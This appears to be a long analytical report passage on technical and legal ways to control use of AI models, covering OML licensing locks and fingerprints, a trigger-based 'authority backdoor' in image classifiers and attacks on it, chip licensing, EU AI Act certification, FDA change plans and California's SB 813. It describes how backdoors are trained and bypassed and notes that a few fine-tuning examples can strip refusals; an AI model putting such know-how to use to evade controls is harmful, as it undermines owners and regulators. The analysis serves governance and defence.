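Let M be the ordinary triage model and x a patient's notes. The hospital computes h(x), a short hash of the notes, and sends it to the owner. The owner uses a secret key k to produce a permission token, p = σ(h(x), k), which works only for those notes. The locked model M* takes both x and p, and it has to meet three conditions, where d measures how far apart two answers are:

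- With the right token, d(M*(x, p), M(x)) ≤ ε₁, so the answer is almost as good as the original's.
- With any other token, d(M*(x, p), M(x)) > ε₂, where ε₂ is larger than ε₁, so the answer is much worse.
- The locked model takes at most 1 + ε₃ times as long to run.

An attacker who has the whole file and has bought many tokens must also be unable to build a version without the lock or forge a token for a new patient.

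A degraded answer from a triage model could be dangerous. The model has only five possible ratings, so a degraded answer looks just like a genuine one, and a nurse whose token had failed might see "non-urgent" beside a patient having a heart attack. The definition also allows the model to refuse to answer, and a medical model should always do so when the token fails.

Even a perfect lock would leak, because a paying customer can save each set of notes with its rating and train a copy on them. Cheng and colleagues show that a copy with an average squared error of ε or less is possible, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the customer has N pairs, where

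N ≥ C(m + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Here m measures the complexity of the type of model and C is a constant. The owner must therefore limit the number of answers it sells to each customer. An owner who only needs to prevent copies with an error of 0.05 or less can sell four times as many answers as one who needs to prevent copies with an error of 0.1. But the paper doesn't give a value for C, so nobody can calculate the limit for a real model, and a better copying method might need fewer pairs. A busy hospital could also reach its limit just by using the model to treat patients.

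The paper also argues that indistinguishability obfuscation, an advanced way of scrambling programs, would be enough to build the lock. This method makes the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing practically impossible to tell apart. The proof looks incomplete, because that property implies only that an attack on one version would also work on the other, so both could still be vulnerable.

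### Which OML designs prevent use

The simplest lock is a signature check in front of the model, but anyone who has the file can delete the check. Cheng and colleagues therefore describe several ways to make the check harder to remove.

| Design | Effect on unauthorised use | Extra computing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Prevents it until someone breaks the lock | Almost none | A determined expert can remove the check |
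| Secure hardware | Prevents it | Moderate | Users must trust the chip maker |
| Homomorphic encryption | Prevents it | 1,000 to 100,000 times | Far too slow for large models |
| A mixture of these | Prevents it | Depends on the mixture | Each part keeps its own weakness |
| OML 1.0 (fingerprints) | Detects it afterwards | Almost none | Private use goes unnoticed |

Obfuscation mixes the check into the model's own calculations. With secure hardware, the weights stay encrypted until an enclave has checked the token. The paper rules this out for large models because GPUs with enclaves weren't yet on sale. Such GPUs are now available, and Cai and colleagues measured little loss of speed on one. Secure hardware looks like the most practical way to prevent unlicensed use, although attackers have extracted keys from such chips.

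Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, and only the owner can decrypt the result. A rating that normally takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours. The owner would also see each rating when decrypting it, so running the model locally would protect less privacy than intended.

OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues consider ready to use, doesn't lock the model. Instead, a company that offers the model to the public signs a licence, puts down a deposit and promises to report every query. Inspectors then send secret fingerprint questions through the public service. The company loses its deposit if the model gives the secret answer to a query the company hasn't reported. If the company can't recognise these questions and hides a share α of its queries, it passes n checks with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. A company that hides 10% has about a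 12% chance of passing 20 checks and a 0.5% chance of passing 50.

In the paper's tests, a model with about 7 billion weights could hold roughly 1,000 fingerprints with little loss of accuracy, and at least half survived ordinary fine-tuning. Cheng acknowledges that the method can't detect private use and that an owner can't take back access once a company has the model. The clinic with stolen weights has paid no deposit, so it has none to forfeit.

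### A model that needs a hardware trigger

In *Authority Backdoor*, first posted in December 2025, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) build the lock into the model's weights during training. They train the model on two versions of each image, one with a small pattern (the trigger) and the correct label, and one with no trigger and a random wrong label. The model learns to classify images correctly only when the trigger is present.

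They tested four types of image classifier on four standard datasets: small photographs in 10 categories (CIFAR-10), small photographs in 100 (CIFAR-100), German road signs (GTSRB), and a more varied set of photographs (Tiny ImageNet). The table shows the percentage accuracy of one type, ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Ordinary model | Locked, with trigger | Locked, without trigger | Locked, after attack |
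|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 6.0 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 69.9 | 13.7 | 68.4 |
| GTSRB | 99.1 | 98.6 | 9.4 | 97.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 56.3 | 53.0 | 5.8 | 14.1 |

The lock works well against a thief who doesn't know about it, though 13.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100 is still far better than the 1% expected from guessing. The researchers also played a thief who suspected a lock and searched for a substitute trigger. This thief did about as well as an authorised user on three of the four datasets (last column).

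To stop this, Yang and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the model's most common answer. If that answer comes up with probability at least q, no change to the image smaller than R can alter it, where

R = σΦ⁻¹(q).

Here σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.9 and q = 0.9, R is about 1.15, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A substitute trigger smaller than R has no effect.

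| Dataset | Smoothed, with trigger | Smoothed, without trigger | Smoothed, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.5 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| GTSRB | 62.8 | 14.6 | 14.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 18.5 | 12.2 | 12.9 |

The attack no longer helped the thief much, but the model became much less accurate for authorised users. Their accuracy on road signs fell from 98.6% to 62.8%, and on Tiny ImageNet it was only slightly higher than the thief's. The guarantee also can't cover every possible pattern, because the genuine trigger has to be able to change the model's answers. The results are for one attack and don't measure how many images the guarantee covers.

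The link to hardware is still only an idea. The trigger is supposed to come from tiny manufacturing differences that make each chip unique, but the experiments used a fixed patch of three by three pixels. Anyone who captured one authorised image could copy the patch and reuse it. The experiments also don't show that the method would work on a language model that reads nurses' notes.

### Chips with a limited allowance

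In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and co-authors proposed offline licensing, in which an AI chip does a limited amount of work and then stops until it receives a new signed licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a simple version. Each licence states its own serial number, which chip it is for and how many clock cycles (the basic ticks of a processor) the chip may run. A regulator signs the licence, and the operator can bring it to a chip with no internet connection.

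Suppose the hospital's chip 412 runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second and starts licence 7 at midnight on 1 March. The licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, enough for 7.7 days of continuous use. At about 5 p.m. on 8 March the meter reaches zero, and the chip checks for another licence. The regulator has already sent licence 8. The chip confirms that the licence is for chip 412, that 8 is higher than 7, that the allowance is reasonable and that the signature is valid. It then records the number 8, resets the meter and keeps running.

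The regulator then refuses to issue licence 9. At about 10 a.m. on 16 March the chip stops, and the hospital can't restart it with anything it has:

| What the hospital tries | Why the chip refuses |
|---|---|
| Licence 8 again | The number isn't higher than the last one used |
| Licence 9 for chip 413 | It names a different chip |
| Licence 8, edited to say 9 | The signature no longer matches |

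The regulator doesn't need to notify anyone for this to work, but it has to wait for the current allowance to run out. If the hospital had three more licences in reserve, the chip could run for up to 31 days after the regulator's decision. Petrie suggests regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. But in his basic design, a chip loses its unused allowance when it powers off, so a hospital without a reserve could lose its triage system in a power cut.

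Clock cycles are easy to count, but counting them doesn't reveal whether a chip is rating patients or training a dangerous model. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list other things a chip could measure, such as arithmetic operations or traffic between chips. A chip could also slow down instead of stopping when its licence runs out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a budget of arithmetic operations, so that a national regulator or treaty body could use renewals as a "pause button" for large training runs.

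### Copies, fine-tuning and released weights

The designs give quite different results on the three tests.

| Design | Exact copy | Fine-tuned version | Copy run without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OML with secure hardware | Stays locked | Possible only if the owner allows it | Doesn't run while the hardware is secure |
| OML 1.0 | Runs | Runs, and many fingerprints survive | Runs, with a risk of detection if public |
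| Hardware trigger | Needs the trigger | May lose the lock | Works badly unless someone finds or copies the trigger |
| Chip licence | Runs on any licensed chip | Runs on any licensed chip | Runs on any licensed or older chip |

Yang and colleagues tried to remove their lock by fine-tuning a strengthened version of the locked model on 100 images without the trigger. Its accuracy without the trigger rose by only 0.4 percentage points. This is a weak test, because a thief might have thousands of images. A lock in secure hardware should resist fine-tuning better, since the thief never sees the weights. But it would also prevent an honest hospital from retraining the model on its own patients' data without the owner's help.

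An owner can't add a lock to weights that people have already downloaded. The owner can release a locked version, but the old files will still run. Of these designs, only chip licensing could affect the old files, because it controls the machine, whichever model is running. Even then, a small triage model might run on an ordinary computer that has no AI chip.

### Objections to locks

The main argument for locks is that they work even on people who ignore other measures. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, also presents mechanisms built into AI chips as a possible alternative to both broad export controls and intrusive surveillance. These mechanisms would affect few devices. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

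A hospital would worry most about the renewal service failing. An expired chip licence could switch off the triage system during an emergency, whereas an expired website certificate produces a warning. Issuing reserve licences, or slowing the chip on expiry instead of stopping it, would help but would also make revocation slower. Using several issuers can also help, depending on how many must sign. If each of three issuers is independently unavailable 1% of the time, renewal fails about 3% of the time when all three must sign, but about 0.03% of the time when any two are enough.

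Having several issuers also makes it harder for any one of them to abuse its control of renewals by raising prices, punishing a critic or shutting down a rival country's computers. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. For OML, Cheng suggests putting the rules in smart contracts, which are programs on a public blockchain, so that everyone can see how the owner grants permission. This would reveal when an owner broke the rules, but an owner could still publish unfair rules and follow them.

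A thief with the regulator's signing key could issue valid licences for any chip. Petrie again proposes requiring several signatures, so that one stolen key isn't enough. Recovery depends on where the chip stores the matching public key. Petrie's design keeps it in the firmware, so an update can replace it, although an owner using forged licences has a strong incentive not to install the update. O'Gara and colleagues describe storing it in memory that nobody can change, which prevents an owner from substituting a false key but leaves the regulator unable to replace the public key if the signing key is stolen.

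Chips without the lock are a growing problem because makers keep selling them. Petrie proposes adding the lock through a firmware update to chips that can already reject unauthorised or outdated firmware, which NVIDIA's documentation suggests the H100 can do. Governments could require the update by law or make it a condition of buying more chips. Petrie estimated in 2024 that this could happen within a year, and that sturdier hardware would take two to four years. A firmware lock would still be vulnerable to physical attack, though Petrie expects that attacking thousands of chips this way would be difficult. Chips that can't take the update would stay unlocked until they wore out or someone replaced them.

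### Chip controls in 2026

Companies already sell hardware with commercial locks. With Intel On Demand, for example, customers must buy a licence to unlock some of a chip's features. Lawmakers have so far concentrated on where AI chips go rather than on making them stop working.

The US Chip Security Act as introduced in May 2025, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, would have required exported AI chips to have location verification within 180 days of the act becoming law. A House committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version doesn't force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown and accepts some existing security practices instead. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which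 relies on a release from the bill's supporters, still describes location verification as a requirement.

Eastland later reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress still had to pass. None of these accounts mentions a licence that a chip needs to keep running. But the bill requires the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft, which could include offline licensing.

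## The EU AI Act and pre-approved changes to medical software

The EU has concentrated on regulating what companies may sell rather than on chips that stop working. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires an outside assessor's certificate for some AI systems and limits how long the certificate lasts. The Act also has rules for when a system has changed so much that it needs a new assessment. These rules come from product safety law, under which a rebuilt machine may count as a new one. They are harder to apply to software that its developer updates every month.

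### Who needs a certificate

The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies in two lists. Annex I covers products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Annex III covers sensitive uses, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and biometrics. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight, a process called conformity assessment.

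For some systems, a notified body (an outside organisation approved by a national authority) must carry out the assessment, but most providers of systems on the Annex III list can do it themselves. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act and is better known as the Digital Omnibus, only biometric systems on that list currently involve notified bodies. Even a biometrics company can generally assess itself if it fully follows official technical standards. A company that sells recruitment software therefore checks its own product and signs a declaration. It receives no certificate that could be revoked, although a national authority can still investigate the product and order it off the market.

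AI in a product goes through whatever procedure the law on that product requires. Some of these laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow standards, and the Omnibus confirms that they can still do so when the product contains high-risk AI.

The triage model is on both lists. Annex III includes emergency patient triage, and software that guides treatment is usually a medical device that an outside assessor, called a notified body, must check. Under the Omnibus, a provider whose system is on both lists follows the product procedure, so the triage developer would need a notified body.

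The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. It isn't obvious which date applies to a triage model covered by both annexes, so its developer would be wise to plan for the earlier one.

Assessors may be in short supply when the rules start. Under certain conditions, the Omnibus lets notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the product rules apply. To continue after it ends, a body needs a designation under the AI Act.

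The rules are more lenient for older systems. If the developer lawfully sells one copy of the triage model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical copies without a new certificate until it significantly changes the design. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption is sensible for exact copies, but it gives developers a reason to delay improvements, because a better version might need a full assessment.

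### How long a certificate lasts

*Article 44* of the EU AI Act limits certificates to five years for Annex I systems and four years for Annex III systems. The notified body can renew a certificate for up to the same period, but only after reassessing the system. A supplement to a certificate is valid only as long as the certificate is.

Both limits are far longer than those for website certificates. If a developer retrains a triage model every month, the model could go through 60 versions before a five-year certificate expires. Expiry therefore does little to protect patients, and much depends on whether the notified body withdraws a certificate when it should.

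If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it can give the provider a deadline to fix the problem. If the provider misses the deadline, the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem, and give its reasons. The provider can appeal. Restriction is a useful option that website certificates lack. If the triage model proved unreliable for children, the body could limit the certificate to adults so that hospitals could keep using the model for them.

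The Act separately requires a provider that learns of a violation to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and to tell the organisations that use it. The hospital might also find out from Eudamed, the EU's database of medical devices and their certificates. A hospital that didn't find out could keep using the system as before.

### When the assessor loses its status

A notified body can close, or the national authority can suspend, restrict or withdraw its designation because the body is no longer competent. The AI Act treats accurate and false certificates differently, whereas browsers rejected both after the DigiNotar breach. Under the text of *Article 36* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the authority must make the body suspend or withdraw any certificate it shouldn't have issued. The table shows how the other certificates can stay valid.

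| What happens to the notified body | What keeps its sound certificates valid | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| It stops assessing AI systems | Another body agrees in writing to take over | Up to nine months |
| The authority suspends or restricts its designation | The authority confirms within a month that the certificates pose no risk and sets a timetable for fixing the problem, or it bars new certificates and somebody competent monitors the existing ones | During the suspension or restriction |
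| The authority withdraws its designation | The provider's national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk, and another body takes responsibility in writing | Nine months, with possible extensions |

Suppose the authority withdraws the designation of the triage developer's assessor on 1 June 2030. The assessor must tell the developer by 11 June. If the developer meets both conditions in the last row, its certificate stays valid until 1 March 2031. The new body has until 1 June 2031 to finish its own assessment, three months after the certificate runs out. The national authority can cover the gap by extending the certificate for three months at a time, up to 12 months in total.

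This harms honest developers much less than rejecting every certificate would, but it works only if the authority can tell which certificates were sound and another notified body has enough staff to take over. If a large body lost its designation, dozens of providers might be looking for a replacement in the same few weeks, and those that failed to find one would lose their certificates even if nothing was wrong with their systems.

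National authorities might also be reluctant to act against an assessor in their own country. Article 37 therefore lets the European Commission itself investigate a notified body. If the Commission finds the body unfit, it asks the member state to act. If the member state doesn't, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the body's designation.

### When a changed system counts as new

A certificate is also of little use once the provider, or someone else, has changed the system too much. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by a Brussels research centre, explains how the Act deals with this. Under Article 3(23), a change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if it meets both of these conditions:

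- The provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment.
- It affects whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The EU's general guide to product rules says that nobody has to repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect, so the new assessment may be shorter than the first. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) doesn't count changes as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and documented them.

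Under Article 25, whoever makes the substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system. If the hospital fine-tunes the triage model on its own records, the developer never planned for this, and the change affects compliance, the hospital takes on the duties of a medical software company, including arranging the new assessment. The developer must give the hospital the information and technical access it needs. According to Legal 500, the Omnibus spelled out this duty in more detail and added fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching it.

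The hospital could probably fine-tune the model without becoming the provider if the developer had planned for this and had covered the method and limits of fine-tuning in the original assessment. A broad assessment takes the developer more work at the start but leaves less for whoever changes the system later.

CERRE applies the definition to the example of a retailer that buys software for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses the software to choose employees for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. CERRE considers this combination likely to be a substantial modification. It also describes four smaller changes but doesn't decide whether they are substantial modifications. The table gives the answer that seems most plausible for each.

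| Change | Substantial? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the software for all its vacancies | Probably | The vendor assessed it only for entry-level shop jobs |
| The retailer retrains it on the past year's applications | Probably not, if the vendor planned for this and the results stay within set limits | The data are of the same kind, but the error rates for some groups may shift |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Only if the new settings are outside the range the vendor assessed | The vendor provided these controls, but some settings could be unfair |
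| The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one | Probably, unless the vendor planned for it | The change significantly affects accuracy |

Small changes from retraining can also add up to exceed a limit. Suppose the vendor's assessment allows the share of women who reach the shortlist to be up to 3 percentage points below the share of men. The original model has a gap of 1 point, and each year's retraining adds another point, so the gap exceeds the limit after the third retraining, when it reaches 4 points. A retailer that compared each version only with the previous one would see three changes of 1 point and might approve them all. CERRE suggests regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, though comparing every version with the original would be simpler.

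Replacing the base model is harder to plan for, because the vendor can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The vendor could specify the tests that any replacement must pass. That might satisfy the wording of Article 3(23), but it would stretch the idea of a planned change, because a new language model can differ from the old one in ways that nobody thought to test.

### An updated system that unsettles others

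In the other main example, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors for surgical patients. Before surgery, System A estimates each patient's risk of death or serious complications. System B uses that estimate to recommend anaesthetic doses. System C monitors patients after surgery and alerts staff sooner if System A rated the patient as high-risk. System D uses System C's output to help allocate beds.

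System A's vendor then retrains it on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But Systems B and C were built around System A's old scores.

Suppose System C treats a risk above 10% as high. Before the update, System A gave an 80-year-old woman a risk of 12%, so System C would alert a nurse after a small change in her heart rate or blood pressure. The new version gives her a more accurate 8%, so System C now alerts a nurse only after a larger change. System C's developer chose the 10% threshold using the old, inflated scores, so staff could now find out about a serious complication too late. The update improved System A but made the hospital's care worse, although each system still matches its certificate.

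According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk treat several connected systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. On that view, the update to System A changes the whole chain. But the draft guidelines deal with classification, and they don't establish that the chain has one provider who must reassess it. Four vendors each sold a part, and the hospital that connected them is the only party that can see the whole chain, though it is probably the least able to test it.

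System A's vendor could warn the hospital before each update. The hospital could then run both the old and new versions on past patients and count how many would cross System C's 10% line. CERRE observes that the Act has few rules on how companies in a supply chain should tell each other about changes. The Act doesn't appear to require someone who modifies a system to tell the original provider, so the hospital would have to write these warnings into its contracts.

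The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification, but they don't seem to have appeared by late November 2026. Legal 500 reported on 20 November that even the guidelines on classification weren't final. Four days later, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported a draft, but it was a template for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights.

CERRE wants the guidelines to list changes that do and don't count, as existing EU guidance on medical software does. It also argues that routine updates should generally stay outside the rules, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the series, and they would benefit from that approach. The argument is still reasonable, because if every retraining required a full assessment, the retailer might keep using a model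 trained on applications from five years ago, which could be less fair than an updated one.

### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their providers must document the model, publish a summary of its training content and have a policy on copyright. Nobody certifies the model, so there is no certificate to revoke.

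As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* classes a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the provider must also evaluate it for serious dangers, report incidents and protect it from theft.

Millions of people could fine-tune such a model, and the Commission didn't want to give all of them a provider's duties. Under its guidelines, a person or company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than one-third as much computing as the original training. Even then, the new provider has to document only the changes and the new training data.

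Developers often keep secret how much computing they used to train a model, so the Commission's 2025 guidelines include two fallback thresholds for anyone who modifies the model and can't find out or estimate the figure.

| What the modifier knows | Threshold for becoming a provider |
|---|---|
| The computing used to train the original | One-third of that amount |
| Only that the original poses a systemic risk | One-third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
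| Only that the original is another general-purpose model | One-third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations |

Suppose a company wants to adapt a model with 400 billion parameters, meaning weights, whose training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations. One-third of that is 10²⁵. The company plans to fine-tune all the weights on 10 million tokens of its own documents, which is roughly 7.5 million English words. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, two to produce the model's output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The fine-tuning therefore takes about

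6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷ = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The threshold is about 400,000 times this amount. To reach 10²⁵ operations, the company would need to train the model on about 4.2 trillion tokens, a third of the 12.5 trillion that the same formula implies for the original training. If the company didn't know how much computing the original training took, the fallback threshold would be 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, still about 140,000 times what its fine-tuning used.

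Under the guidelines, anything the original provider does to the model after the main training run, before or after release, counts as further work on the same model. The one-third test doesn't apply, and the provider's existing duties continue, including the duty to keep the documentation up to date. An original provider that fine-tuned the model on the same 10 million tokens would have to record the change if it affected the documentation, but an outside company would have no such duty under these rules.

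### Whether computing is a good measure

The one-third rule is easy to apply. A company can estimate its computing use with one multiplication before it spends any money, and a regulator can check the estimate against cloud bills. Under a test based on behaviour, the company might not know which rules applied until it had finished training and testing the model. The one-third rule also keeps hobbyists and small firms from having to hire lawyers. The European Commission says it intends modifiers to become providers only in exceptional cases, but its guidelines aren't binding and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

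But the amount of computing is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, since fine-tuning on as few as ten examples can remove most of a model's refusals. A company could strip the safeguards from the 400-billion-parameter model with a few dollars' worth of examples and publish the result without becoming a provider. A company that used 10²⁵ operations to teach the model Finnish would have to write the documentation even if the training made the model no more dangerous.

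The high-risk rules fill part of this gap because they depend on what a system is for rather than how much computing went into it. CERRE describes a company that builds a recruitment tool by sending CVs and written instructions to a general-purpose chatbot. The company doesn't change any weights, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose. A hospital that turned the same chatbot into a triage tool would be in a similar position.

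A system's purpose can also be unclear. If a company gives all its employees a chatbot and someone in the personnel department asks it to compare two job candidates, it is hard to say whether the company has created a recruitment system. An AI agent might even rank candidates as part of a larger task without anyone choosing that use.

The biggest remaining gap is a low-compute modification with no declared purpose, such as a version of a popular model with its refusals removed. The modifier uses too little computing to count as a provider of the model and doesn't sell it for any use on the high-risk lists. Regulators could close some of this gap by also treating anyone who deliberately removes safeguards and publishes the result as a provider, however little computing it took. That rule would be less predictable than the one-third rule, but people who set out to remove a model's refusals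 usually know they are doing so. It would miss people who weaken safeguards by accident. Requiring them to run a short safety test before publication might be fairer than giving them a provider's full duties.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has a more detailed process for planned changes. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress exempted changes that follow a "predetermined change control plan", which the FDA reviews along with the device. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024.

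A plan has three parts, which for the triage model might look like this:

- **Description of modifications.** The developer will retrain the model up to twice a year on new records from similar emergency departments. The model will keep the same inputs and the same five ratings.
- **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the developer will collect the data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The new version must miss no more than 1 of 473 life-threatening cases that it hasn't seen before, and its error rates for men and women must be similar. Hospitals will get advance notice and a way to return to the old version.
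- **Impact assessment.** The developer explains the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes might affect one another, and how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

The pass mark in the protocol isn't enough by itself. A model that really misses 1 in 100 life-threatening cases has about a 5% chance of passing this test. If the developer trained ten such models and tested each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passed would be

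1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The protocol should therefore also limit how many times the developer can retry after a failure, or raise the pass mark with each attempt.

The plan applies only to the device that the FDA reviewed it with. If the company also sells software that reads X-rays, that software needs its own plan. A company also cannot use updates to change the standard that later products are compared with. Many devices reach the US market because they are similar to one already on sale, and a company using this route may compare its new device only with the version that the FDA originally reviewed, not with a version modified under a plan.

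The guidance allows for changes that differ from one site to another, so the developer could include a separate fine-tuned version for each hospital. But the plan gives permission to the manufacturer, so it normally wouldn't cover a model that a hospital retrained on its own initiative.

Several kinds of change still need a new submission. The developer couldn't use the plan to turn the triage model into a tool for diagnosing heart attacks, because that is a new intended use. The developer would also usually need the FDA's agreement to change the plan itself, for example by accepting two missed cases instead of one. The ordinary rules apply to any change the plan doesn't mention, so a minor correction may not need a submission but a new type of model probably would. The developer can't use the plan to release a version that fails the tests, and selling that version without an authorisation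 the law requires is illegal.

The EU's exception for planned changes follows the same idea but specifies much less about what a plan must contain. This matters most for systems that providers assess themselves. An FDA reviewer can reject a plan that is too vague, but a recruitment software company in the EU decides whether its own plan is adequate. It has an incentive to describe future changes as broadly as possible. The triage developer would have less freedom, because a notified body would review its assessment.

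Neither approach deals well with the hospital's four connected systems. A reviewer who approves System A's plan looks mainly at System A and may not know that System C uses its scores. An impact assessment could list the other products known to use a device's output and require the manufacturer to warn the makers of those products, but a manufacturer often doesn't know what its customers have connected to the device.

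### How the FDA withdraws permission

There doesn't seem to be a legal procedure for withdrawing a change plan while leaving the device's authorisation in place. The FDA's powers over that authorisation depend on how the device reached the market.

Manufacturers of the riskiest devices must get premarket approval by showing that the device is safe and effective. The FDA can withdraw this approval after giving the manufacturer notice and a chance for a hearing. It can also suspend the approval if there is a reasonable probability that further sales would cause serious harm or death.

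Most AI devices instead have a clearance, which the FDA grants when a device is similar enough to an existing one. A clearance can be harder to take back. In 2008 the FDA cleared a knee implant, then decided it had made a mistake and rescinded the clearance. The implant's new owner sued. In *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA should have used its formal procedure for reclassifying devices, which requires public notice and a chance to comment. An issuer that discovers an error in its assessment may therefore be unable to revoke the authorisation quickly.

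If a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, the FDA can act against the device instead of its authorisation. It can order the manufacturer to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals to stop using it, and can then require a recall. For software, a recall may mean installing a corrected version. Hospitals on the triage developer's customer list would get the warning and the correction, but the clinic with stolen weights would get neither because it isn't on the list.

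## California's SB 813 and the model certificate it dropped

Developers go through EU or FDA assessment because they can't lawfully sell certain products without it. California's Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) originally would have made certification voluntary and encouraged it by letting a company use it as a defence if its certified model injured someone. The version the governor signed on 9 September 2026 did not provide for certifying models.

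### The defence proposed in March 2025

The March 2025 text of *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025) would have the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Each body would have to submit a plan for its audits. The Attorney General would judge the plan, the body's staff and the body's independence from the AI industry, but couldn't change the plan. A designation would last three years.

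The plan had to explain how the body would set the scope and duration of a certificate, and which updates would require a new one. The EU AI Act sets maximum terms and defines substantial modification, whereas SB 813 left these decisions to each body. One body might have certified the triage model for a year and required a new certificate after any retraining, while another might have certified it for three years and allowed any retraining that kept the error rate below 1 in 100.

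A body had to decertify any model or application that fell short of its requirements. The Attorney General could revoke the body's own designation for any of five reasons:

- Its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It systematically failed to follow the plan.
- It lost its independence from the industry.
- New technology made its methods obsolete.
- A model or application it had certified caused significant harm.

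A body could therefore have lost its designation over one bad triage model, even if its other audits were sound. The bill had no rule for what would then happen to the other certificates the body had issued.

Certification gave defendants an "affirmative defense", which lets a defendant escape liability even if the claimant's account is true. In a lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, the defendant only had to show that the model or application was certified when the injury happened. The defense didn't apply to claims of intentional misconduct.

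Suppose the body decertified the triage model on 12 March. The hospital could have used the defence against a patient injured by a wrong rating on 10 March, but not against one injured on 14 March. It would have lost this protection even if the model kept running, so it would have had a strong reason to check the certificate regularly. But the bill didn't expressly require the body to publish decertifications or notify users, so the hospital might have found out only when a patient sued.

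### Arguments over the 2025 text

In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, the California Senate Judiciary Committee objected mainly to the defence. The committee read it as protecting any party, including a company that used a certified system negligently. In its example, a company buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and uses the cars anyway. If a car kills a pedestrian, the family can't hold the company or the developer liable. The committee also warned that companies would avoid looking for dangers so that nobody could accuse them of causing harm intentionally.

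Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become one of the certifying bodies, sponsored the bill. A group of academics and civil society experts also supported it, arguing that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies and that independent experts could keep standards up to date. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, stressed that the standards would be voluntary and that developers who failed to meet them could lose their certificates.

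The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, so a company that met good standards set by the certifying body could show this without a special defence. If the standards were poor, the defence would leave injured people without a remedy. This seems the strongest argument against the defence, because an injured person could lose all compensation for the sake of a fairly small benefit to careful companies.

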